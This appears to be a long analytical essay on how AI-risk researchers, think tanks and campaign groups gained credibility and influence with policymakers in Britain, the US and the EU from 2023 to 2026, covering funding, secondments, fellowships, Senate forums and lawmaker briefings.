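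CLTR and GovAI differed from them mainly in having spent years studying extreme risks from very capable AI, which ministers suddenly wanted to know about in early 2023. The comparison is rough, since a publicly funded institute may have less personal contact with ministers than two former civil servants do, and officials may have consulted its staff privately. Still, it suggests that the subject mattered more than the relationship. Earlier ties probably helped most at the next stage, when officials had to choose among a handful of specialists and bring them in quickly. GovAI could lend staff to DSIT within months partly because it already had researchers who understood how a department works, including its head of policy, Anderljung, who had been a specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office.

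Ritchie and colleagues say Sunak had extensive connections in Silicon Valley, and the company executives urged him to hold a summit shortly before he announced one. They may have persuaded him, although a House of Lords committee had proposed an international summit on AI ethics in 2018, and he was looking for a global role for Britain anyway. If they did, the most important relationship in 2023 was between Sunak and the executives, and no think tank had built it.

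### The dispute over seconded experts

Politico's report also included criticism of this approach. Aitken said arguments about existential risk had been "very much on the fringes of credible discussion" six months earlier. She called them a dangerous distraction from present problems such as bias, privacy and copyright, and thought the taskforce gave too much weight to industry and too little to the communities AI affects. Jack Stilgoe, of the publicly funded research programme Responsible AI, worried that a narrow range of interests might capture the agenda. He also dismissed alignment as a false solution to "an imaginary problem".

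Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER, questioned his own colleagues' independence. He said he had expressed reservations about a push to move people straight from existential-risk organisations into policymaking posts. He said people like him "can't be trusted as objective and fair regulators or scholars" while they have such deep connections to the bodies they want to regulate.

Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, chaired its advisory board while working on AI strategy and governance at DeepMind. GovAI acknowledged on its website that such dual roles called for careful attention to conflicts of interest. Politico found that effective altruist donors had funded three of the taskforce's four main partner organisations. Open Philanthropy, the largest of those donors, had given Krueger a $1 million grant and was also GovAI's largest funder, according to GovAI's annual report. Andrea Miotti of Conjecture,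 who took the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, thought this part of the movement had become subservient to the AI companies. He spoke of regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the industry they are meant to govern.

Whittlestone, the secondee at the centre of the dispute, agreed with much of the criticism. She told Politico that she shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit. She told TIME that extreme risks were now getting so much attention that she almost worried it had "gone too far", at the expense of inequality, disinformation and concentrations of power. She had encouraged officials to bring in specialists in AI ethics. After the summit, CLTR called on the government to draw on a wider base of civil society expertise. Whittlestone deserves credit for making the critics' case to officials,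 but she still held one of the few advisory places available.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Michael Levine, replied that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before the current companies existed, and that many of the organisation's grantees supported strong regulation over industry's objections. The outcome supports him on this point, since CLTR wanted firmer rules than companies' voluntary promises and the government declined to make them. If anyone captured British policy in 2023, it seems more likely to have been the AI companies than the think tanks, but ministers had favoured light regulation since well before Sunak met the chief executives.

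The government denied that its policy was narrow, and a spokesperson told Politico that it had consulted widely on the white paper and received a broad range of views. The government also disputed the influence of effective altruism on its AI policy and described Clifford as "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". In a statement to Parliament after the summit, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 9th November 2023* (2023), ministers said they had gathered views from hundreds of British stakeholders.

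These replies show that many people had access, but the critics weren't quite disputing that. The white paper consultation was about leaving AI to existing regulators, while the taskforce and the summit had a different subject. On 12 October, the British Academy (2023) held a round table with DSIT, one of four official events before the summit. Participants told officials that near-term risks needed attention too, and that dwelling on speculative ones might undermine public confidence. The summit's focus stayed on frontier AI. The government had already fixed that focus, so people who spoke in October could at best adjust an agenda that others had helped to shape in the summer.

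The claim that existential risk crowded out present harms is harder to establish. The taskforce's £100 million was never meant for work on bias or privacy. Ministers first intended it for infrastructure and procurement, so the turn to safety mainly displaced an industrial project. Regulators remained responsible for everyday harms, and in February 2024 the government announced more money for them. The issues critics raised may still have lost the attention of the prime minister and his senior advisers in 2023, which is limited and does not show up in budgets.

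Kemp's objection is the hardest for the government to answer, because the taskforce's purpose was to hire people who understood frontier models. In 2023 most of those people had worked for the companies, taken money from the same few donors, or studied under someone who had. Hogarth could sell his shares, but a seconded researcher keeps her professional ties, and her employer may depend on them for its next grant. DSIT could have asked secondees to declare their funders and industry ties publicly. It could also have seconded their critics.

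## Which AI experts did Washington and Brussels consult in 2023, and why those?

Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the British network, had been paying for AI policy expertise in Washington since 2019 and spent much more there than in Britain. This attempt to use money to build credibility in advance is well documented, because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants and reporters and senators have scrutinized the recipients.

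### From a Georgetown think tank to an executive order

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). The grant paid to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies how new technologies affect national security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had already worked in government, where he ran IARPA, the research organisation of the American intelligence agencies, as Muehlhauser noted in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

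Two more grants followed in 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* lists $8 million in January, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.9 million, bringing the total since 2019 to about $102 million. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who are also Open Philanthropy's main donors. By the time the funding passed $100 million, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports.

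Matheny held senior posts in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, not CSET's donors. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The article presents the hiring arrangement as a possible conflict of interest. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

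In 2022 Matheny became head of RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published that October. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, which brings the year's total to $26 million. Matheny could decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy cited his past work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House as a reason for the April gift, so it was backing him at least as much as RAND.

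President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most capable models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Accounts differ on how much of the order RAND wrote. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the committee responsible for science and technology, demanded an explanation in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited a second Politico report, from December 2023, that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. RAND's spokesperson had described a smaller contribution, consisting of initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September.

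Cruz strongly opposed the order, and he accuses RAND in the same letter of helping the administration to censor conservatives. His account of the drafting relies mostly on press reports. But RAND clearly had some part in the order. Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action expected" the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

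### What the money may have changed

The presidential order came less than five years after the $55 million in funding. The grants and job moves are well documented, but they don't show that officials would have turned to anyone else without them. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official before he ran anything Open Philanthropy funded, so a president who wanted a technology adviser with that background could have hired him straight from government. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House, so he already knew people there when the 2023 grants arrived. RAND had been writing for officials for about seventy years.

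If Open Philanthropy looks for grantees whom officials are likely to trust, those grantees will tend to end up in important jobs, and Open Philanthropy will look influential, even if the grants make no difference.

The match between Alstott's recommendations and the order is also weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks. In July seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about risks, so the administration was already moving towards Section 4 two months before he testified. Other people were also proposing similar rules. RAND may have supplied the wording for a decision that officials had mostly made. That would still be influence, because the wording of a reporting rule determines which companies it covers, but much less than setting the policy.

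The money probably mattered most by increasing the number of suitable people. Without it, Georgetown would hardly have hired 50 specialists in AI and national security in 2019, when few politicians were interested. When politicians became interested, officials had more experts to choose from, many of whom had spent two or three years writing for government readers. This is close to what Dafoe meant by field-building, and it is consistent with Buchanan's account that he did the same work at Georgetown and in the White House because he believed in it.

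### How Horizon pays and places its fellows

Donors can also pay for people to work inside an office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The non-profit grew out of a project that Open Philanthropy started with nearly $3 million in 2022. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works and how to write for officials. They then talk to possible hosts, and if a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays for a full-time post of one or two years.

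Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates $70,000, plus money for health insurance. Zwetsloot said Horizon kept pay well below what technology companies offer to avoid attracting people who would later refuse an ordinary government salary. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service's advertisement for applicants, states that fellows' work is "fully supervised and directed by their host organization".

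By October 2023, four Senate offices with a large role in AI policy each had a Horizon fellow. Politico asked each office what its fellow did.

| Senator | Part in AI policy in 2023 | Fellow's field | What the office told Politico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Heinrich (Democrat) | Joint host of the Senate's AI forums | AI | The fellow always worked under senior staff |
| Mike Rounds (Republican) | Joint host of the forums | AI | No reply |
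| Todd Young (Republican) | Joint host of the forums | Biosecurity | The fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Joint author of a plan to license AI companies | AI; had come straight from OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |

The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee each had one fellow, and the Senate committee had since hired its fellow permanently. At least two fellows attended the first of the Senate's AI forums, which was closed to the press and the public.

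Horizon is good evidence that advisers don't always need years of personal contact with officials. An engineer who knew nobody in Washington could apply, train for ten weeks and then write briefings for a senator, who would trust the work because it came from her own staff. The organisation was also new, though its founders knew Washington from CSET. It succeeded partly because Congress employs few people with technical training and offices badly wanted them. Both supporters and critics of the programme told Politico that this shortage explained much of its growth.

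Horizon's programme is ordinary in form. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists it among many other schemes, including one run by an engineers' institute, and TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) reports that this older programme expected to place 24 technologists in Congress that year. Horizon differs in how much of its money came from one source. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Zwetsloot said Horizon had several funders, and its named donors include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

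Evidence that a fellow changed a law or a vote is much harder to find. The Examiner counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and notes that Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions her work "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill on chip exports while a Horizon fellow worked in his office, but the office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Someone close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows disagreed about such controls. Congress had passed no licensing law by the end of 2024, despite the fellow in Blumenthal's office.

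*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, reports that every fellow who finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service, but that it was too early to judge how much it had affected their careers. People who apply for a government fellowship presumably already want to work in government.

### Whom the White House met

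The White House began its public consultations on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Biden joined them briefly. They were there because of the companies they ran, like the executives Sunak met later that month. In June Biden met a group of researchers and campaigners in San Francisco, including Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on racial bias in facial recognition, and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media companies. In July the vice president met leaders of unions, consumer groups and civil rights organisations. Nine days later the administration announced the seven companies' voluntary promises.

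The administration also had its own experts. Buchanan was by then its special adviser on AI, and people concerned about discrimination had held senior posts there before the companies arrived. The sociologist Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office and had led work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022 on matters such as privacy and biased algorithms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote it as a White House adviser.

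RAND helped with the executive order's section on the most capable models, and the order also had whole sections on civil rights and workers. It therefore covered the concerns of two groups of outside experts who disagreed about which risks mattered most, and both groups had former colleagues in the White House. This fits the claim that relationships with policymakers help, but a Democratic administration would probably have addressed civil rights even if it had known no one at Brown.

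### The Senate's AI Insight Forums

In June 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced a series of closed meetings on AI because he thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject. He and three other senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, hosted nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December. The group later published a list of everyone who took part. The table sorts the list's 174 entries, which include five people who came twice, by the affiliation printed beside each name.

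| Type of participant | All nine forums | First forum | Long-term risks | National security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and investors | 68 | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Universities | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Unions | 16 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Think tanks | 23 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Advocacy groups and other non-profits | 32 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Others, such as state officials | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
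| Total | 174 | 31 | 17 | 21 |

Business had 77 places, or 44% of the total. Its share was 61% at the first forum, which drew most of the attention because Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman were there. Some classifications are debatable. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, counts under think tanks because he came as chair of one. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, found a similar share when the series was two-thirds complete, with 44 of the first 108 participants from industry.

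Before the first meeting, more than 70 artists who work with generative AI wrote to Schumer to complain that nobody like them was on the list, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023). Schumer replied that the group was "balanced and diverse" and included labour, civil rights and academic voices. More than 65 senators attended but were not allowed to ask questions, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology companies a "terrible precedent". Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who spoke at the fourth forum, told Miller that she was unhappy with the balance of the first forum but thought the later ones were better.

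The reasons for inviting people varied. The company heads controlled the technology, and the union leaders spoke for millions of workers, many of whom voted for Schumer's party. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian, who both attended the second forum, had recently written the government's principles on AI. Others had held high office, including a former secretary of homeland security and a former senator. Some people had little history in Washington, such as Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Berkeley group that had concentrated on technical research into AI risk. He was one of 17 speakers at the forum on long-term risks, which Schumer began by giving each of them up to thirty seconds to state the probability of doom and of a good outcome.

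Schmidt is the best example of someone whose earlier work helped him later. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the official National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report recommended raising government spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year. When the commission closed, he hired its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, and at least 13 more of its staff for a private think tank, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus*. Bajraktari attended the second forum, where everyone agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended. The senators put the $32 billion into their policy roadmap in May 2024.

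A ready proposal, with its authors available to explain it, thus ended up in an official document three years later. But the commission had the authority of Congress behind it, as the Solarium Commission did in cybersecurity. Its proposal was also easy to agree with, since few people at a meeting about innovation would oppose more money for research. The roadmap only encouraged other senators to find the money.

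Many of those who had attended the forums were disappointed with the resulting roadmap. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) found praise chiefly from companies such as IBM, whose chief executive had been at the first forum. The president of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had spoken at the forum on privacy and had the same formal access as the company heads, but came away with much less. The group complained that the roadmap "de-emphasizes or is silent on key public interest values".

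### The argument over funders' interests

Politico's October article started a sharper dispute about Open Philanthropy than the British one. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had attended the first forum, feared that the network would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought that licensing, which several experts with Open Philanthropy funding supported, would protect the few companies able to meet the conditions. Venkatasubramanian called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also worried about timing, because Congress soon loses interest in technology: "There's a sense that we get one shot". He was describing a policy window, and if he is right, attention to one risk comes at the expense of another.

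The critics' strongest points were about money. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The official who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just become a trustee of the body that helps oversee the company. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

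Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that the organisation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing Horizon's fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He denied that anyone involved was after money. He argued that rules for the most capable models would fall hardest on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller ones. Venkatasubramanian and other experts disagreed because large companies can most easily afford to comply. Both effects are possible, since a licence costs the leading companies money immediately but may also keep out a rival that would otherwise have caught up.

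Anthropic's own position doesn't fit the suspicion very well. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Altman of OpenAI was asking Congress for it. If Open Philanthropy's grantees were working for Anthropic's profits, they were promoting a policy that one of its founders had publicly rejected. Moskovitz also promised to put any returns from his investment into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving the same year.)

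These replies address financial motives better than policy motives. A donor who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone has a policy interest at least as strong as a shareholder's, and an official who reads a fellow's memo might reasonably want to know about that interest. Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. But Politico found a document from August 2022 stating that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also stated that candidates need not hold any particular worldview, but it suggests that the first fellows came from a narrower group than Horizon's later description implies.

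RAND's case was similar. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, that RAND had reviewed Matheny's role at Anthropic for conflicts, and that analysts could study catastrophic risks and present harms at the same time. Yet in April 2023 Alstott had sent outside allies a detailed plan for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He noted that it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep his name and the document off the public internet. Hiday explained that the plan wasn't final. Congressional offices often receive unfinished drafts, but a staff member who got a plan from a senior RAND scientist would probably give it some of the respect she gives RAND, even though RAND had not reviewed it.

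"Undisclosed" is too strong for most of this. Horizon lists its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants, which is how reporters found them. But that only helps people who look for the information. Horizon and RAND could have answered much of the criticism by naming the relevant funders at the top of any memo or draft they gave to an office.

Other donors had done this earlier. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. The Tech Transparency Project, which criticises large technology companies, counts at least 24 people placed in federal agencies through a fellowship programme that Schmidt helped to fund, some in fields where he had investments. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". He was a well-placed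 critic, having himself moved from a university to the White House and back, though openly and as an adviser to the president.

The published record gives only limited support to the fear that extinction crowded out every other concern about AI. One of the nine Senate forums was about long-term risks, and it had 17 of the 174 places. The others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and several speakers at the long-term forum used their time to talk about present harms. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who takes the risk of extinction seriously, told Miller that the people there who put the probability of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

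His remark is close to what 17 AI policy specialists told Kevin Wei and colleagues in interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a conference paper on how industry might capture American regulation. The specialists worried mainly that companies would bring about weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the industry's hold on academic research, and nine its control of information.

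The impressions of 17 people can't show how often capture happens, but the ranking is useful. If experts are right that setting the agenda matters more than lobbying over particular clauses, counting seats at a forum will miss much of the industry's influence, because the hosts choose the subjects beforehand. Philanthropists can have a similar influence by helping to decide what think tanks study years before a senator asks about it.

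### A former minister and the AI Act

Brussels had done much of its consulting before 2023. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to advise it on AI, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER. In 2021 it proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. ChatGPT led lawmakers to reopen part of the text, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for companies that make foundation models. The final negotiations with national governments nearly broke down over those duties.

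Cédric O was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's first presidential campaign and later France's minister for digital affairs, until May 2022. In 2023 he became an adviser and shareholder at Mistral, a new Paris company that builds language models. That June he helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives warned that Parliament's version of the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the law and another former French minister, accused Mistral of defending its business rather than the public interest.

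Mistral was only a few months old and could not have spent years cultivating officials, so it took on O, a former French minister. This reverses the route of a Horizon fellow, who gains credibility by joining a senator's office, and it is at least as quick if the company can find a former minister. It is not a clear case of influence, however, because Germany and Italy took the same position as France, and O had not served in either government. Germany had its own AI company to protect, Aleph Alpha, and Macron wanted a French rival to the American companies for reasons unrelated to O.

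The three governments got only part of what they wanted, because the agreement that negotiators reached in December kept binding rules. Companies must document all general-purpose models, with exemptions for many open ones, and must also assess and reduce serious risks from models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Mistral lost the argument over principle, but the models it had released by then were open and far below that threshold, so the rules had little immediate effect on it. In February 2024 the company announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament were angry, because they had heard for months that lighter rules would help Europe depend less on American companies.

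## How long does it take to gain credibility, and can newcomers do it quickly?

Mistral got a hearing in Brussels within months by bringing in a former minister. Most newcomers can't do that, and if the claim that credibility builds slowly is right, they will need years to develop comparable ties. Testing that claim requires finding out how long each route to officials takes and what people have obtained through it. An adviser may get a meeting within a week and still be far from credible.

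### Routes that take years

Government service is usually the slowest way to gain credibility. The founders of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had already had civil service careers when it began work in 2020, and its staff briefed the prime minister's advisers on AI three years later. Counting all those years as time needed to get the briefing would be misleading, though, because the founders spent them doing other useful work.

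A secondment can start quickly once a department wants someone. GovAI, for example, lent staff to DSIT within months. It may take much longer to become someone a department wants. Whittlestone had worked on AI policy for about five years before DSIT took her on for one day a week. But a long wait isn't always necessary, since a Horizon fellow can reach a Senate office after ten weeks of part-time training.

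How quickly advisers gain trust by answering officials' questions depends on how often the officials ask. In the earlier illustrative example, an official who began with 50% confidence in her adviser reached 90% after ten accurate reports. That takes about five months if she asks a question every fortnight, and five years if she asks two a year. In an emergency she might ask ten in a week, but she won't find out until later whether the answers were right.

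Forecasters also have to wait for events to test their predictions. In August 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of how AI might develop up to 2026, and many readers later thought it had held up well. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published a new scenario, *AI 2027*. The following month, nearly four years after the first forecast, the American vice president, J. D. Vance, told an interviewer that he had read the new one. Kokotajlo's forecasting record can't fully explain why, because he had also worked at OpenAI and left in a well-publicised dispute, and Vance mentioned that he had recently been a guest on the interviewer's podcast.

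### Two months on Capitol Hill

Akash Wasil had done little policy work when he began a project at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in March 2023. He describes what followed, under the name Orpheus, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with hath. CAIS was preparing a response to a federal agency's request for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and Wasil wanted to know what people in Congress would think of his ideas, which included licensing the most capable systems. He consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Most had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one prominent person told him not to go to Congress.

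He went in May, with CAIS's approval, and sent a short email to many of the staff who handled technology policy. In it he gave his affiliation, described CAIS in a line or two and mentioned that he was working on the response to the agency. By the end of June he had held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He usually introduced himself and CAIS, talked about the risks advanced AI poses to global security, outlined his ideas and stopped for questions. Many of the questions were basic, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. Staff also wanted to know how to regulate AI without losing to China.

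Many of the staff Wasil met asked whether he had a draft bill. He didn't, and the response to the agency was more than 20 pages long. He concluded that he should have brought legislative text and, from the start, a one-page summary. Kingdon describes successful advocates as waiting around government with a proposal ready, but these staff asked Wasil for one the first time they met him.

Wasil mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who usually rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. He met two members of Congress through their staff. About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill on AI or taking a large part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help with legislation, or roughly one for every fifteen meetings. He thinks most of the trip's value lay in finding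 them.

Another new group, the Center for AI Policy, had a similar experience. By the time of the interview *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, two of its members, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, had met more than 50 staffers and were drafting a model bill. Wasil doesn't credit his meetings with any bill or vote, but the meetings are good evidence that a newcomer can get access to Congress in weeks. The fact that he gained four allies suggests that a few relationships can begin that quickly too.

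### Borrowing a famous name

Wasil made his best-known contribution to AI policy before he went to Washington, when he helped draft a statement that CAIS published on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Wasil had expected little of the statement, but he now guesses that helping to write one good sentence had more than 100 times the impact of many other things he does.

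Hinton's name carried particular weight. His research on neural networks underlies modern AI, and on 1 May he had announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. An official has reason to listen to someone who warns against the product that made his name, because he seems to have nothing to gain by it. (At 75 he was also near the end of his career, so leaving cost him less than it would have cost a younger researcher.)

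Politicians responded quickly. Within days, Sunak told reporters that his government was looking at the warning very carefully. He had already discussed existential threats with three of the signatories six days before the statement came out, but few advisers get a public answer from a prime minister within a week. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement out to the European Parliament.

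This route is fast only for the people who collect the signatures. Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s and had earned his standing by making them work, not by predicting their effects on society. In 2016 he did make a checkable forecast, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and said hospitals should stop training them. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists. Politicians who took his warning seriously relied more on his eminence and his understanding of the technology than on his record as a forecaster.

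A famous name also does not ensure that officials take the advice. Hinton told the BBC in 2024 that he had recommended a universal basic income to people in Downing Street who consulted him, but Britain did not introduce one.

### ControlAI's briefings in Westminster

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, had criticised AI companies' influence in 2023 while at Conjecture, but the group reports that it had no contacts in Parliament when it began briefing members in late 2024. Its policy adviser in London describes the first months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025).

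García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to parliamentarians she didn't know, and kept writing if they didn't answer. Nobody was angry with her, and some thanked her for persisting. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, usually with a colleague, in meetings of about 45 minutes. At least four-fifths of them knew AI mainly from occasionally using chatbots. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff, so hardly anyone in these offices had time to read about AI.

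At the end of each briefing, ControlAI asked members to sign a short text that cites the 2023 statement on extinction, warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI met signed it, although staff and MPs who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

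García Martínez writes that, as an adviser at a campaign group, she lacks "the authority or perceived credibility to make this case convincingly" on her own. So she showed members the 2023 statement and let them read the signatories' names. If they suspected the chief executives of talking up their products, she pointed to Hinton, Bengio and employees who had given up valuable shares to speak out. The list became more impressive in 2024, when two signatories, Hinton and Hassabis, won Nobel Prizes. She also brought opinion polls and press cuttings, which members often asked to keep.

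The campaign then sped up. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. The number rose steadily to between 40 and 50, and then supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less effort. By February 2026 there were more than 100 supporters. She had given about as many first briefings since May 2025 as before, so the faster growth came mostly from members signing more readily, or signing without a briefing from her. ControlAI may have become better known or better at explaining itself, and hesitant MPs could now also see colleagues' names on the list.

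The same method has worked for one person in Canada. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes leaving a post as a safety scientist in Bengio's research group to run ControlAI's work there. He has briefed more than 135 of the roughly 430 federal lawmakers since July 2025, and over 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the Canadian version of the statement.

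### How fast is that?

According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, ControlAI had 125 British signatories by 5 May 2026, sixteen months after the start date the article gives for the campaign. About three full-time staff had worked on it. The article compares the campaign with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest and cheapest. Its two writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

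The ranking depends on which legislators are counted. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were split almost equally between MPs and peers. Several of the other campaigns counted only MPs, and this campaign compares less favourably when measured by MPs per month.

| Campaign | What MPs did | MPs | Time | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, from 2005 | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 10 |
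| People's Pledge, from 2011 | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | About 7 |
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Signed the statement on superintelligence | About 46 | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | Backed a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 3 |

ControlAI had the hardest start of the four. Climate change and the EU were familiar subjects, the People's Pledge had a well-connected director and signed up Boris Johnson within ten days, and the Big Ask had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. lgonza points out that when ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI still seems to have recruited MPs about as fast as an ordinary climate campaign, which is impressive for a few strangers with an odd-sounding subject.

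### From signatures to a bill

Signatures are public, so they are better evidence of an effect than a polite meeting. They also led to parliamentary action. In January 2026, members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates. One peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction and to prevent its development in Britain, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records another citing the Warnock committee, which recommended limits on human embryo research before scientists could reach those limits.

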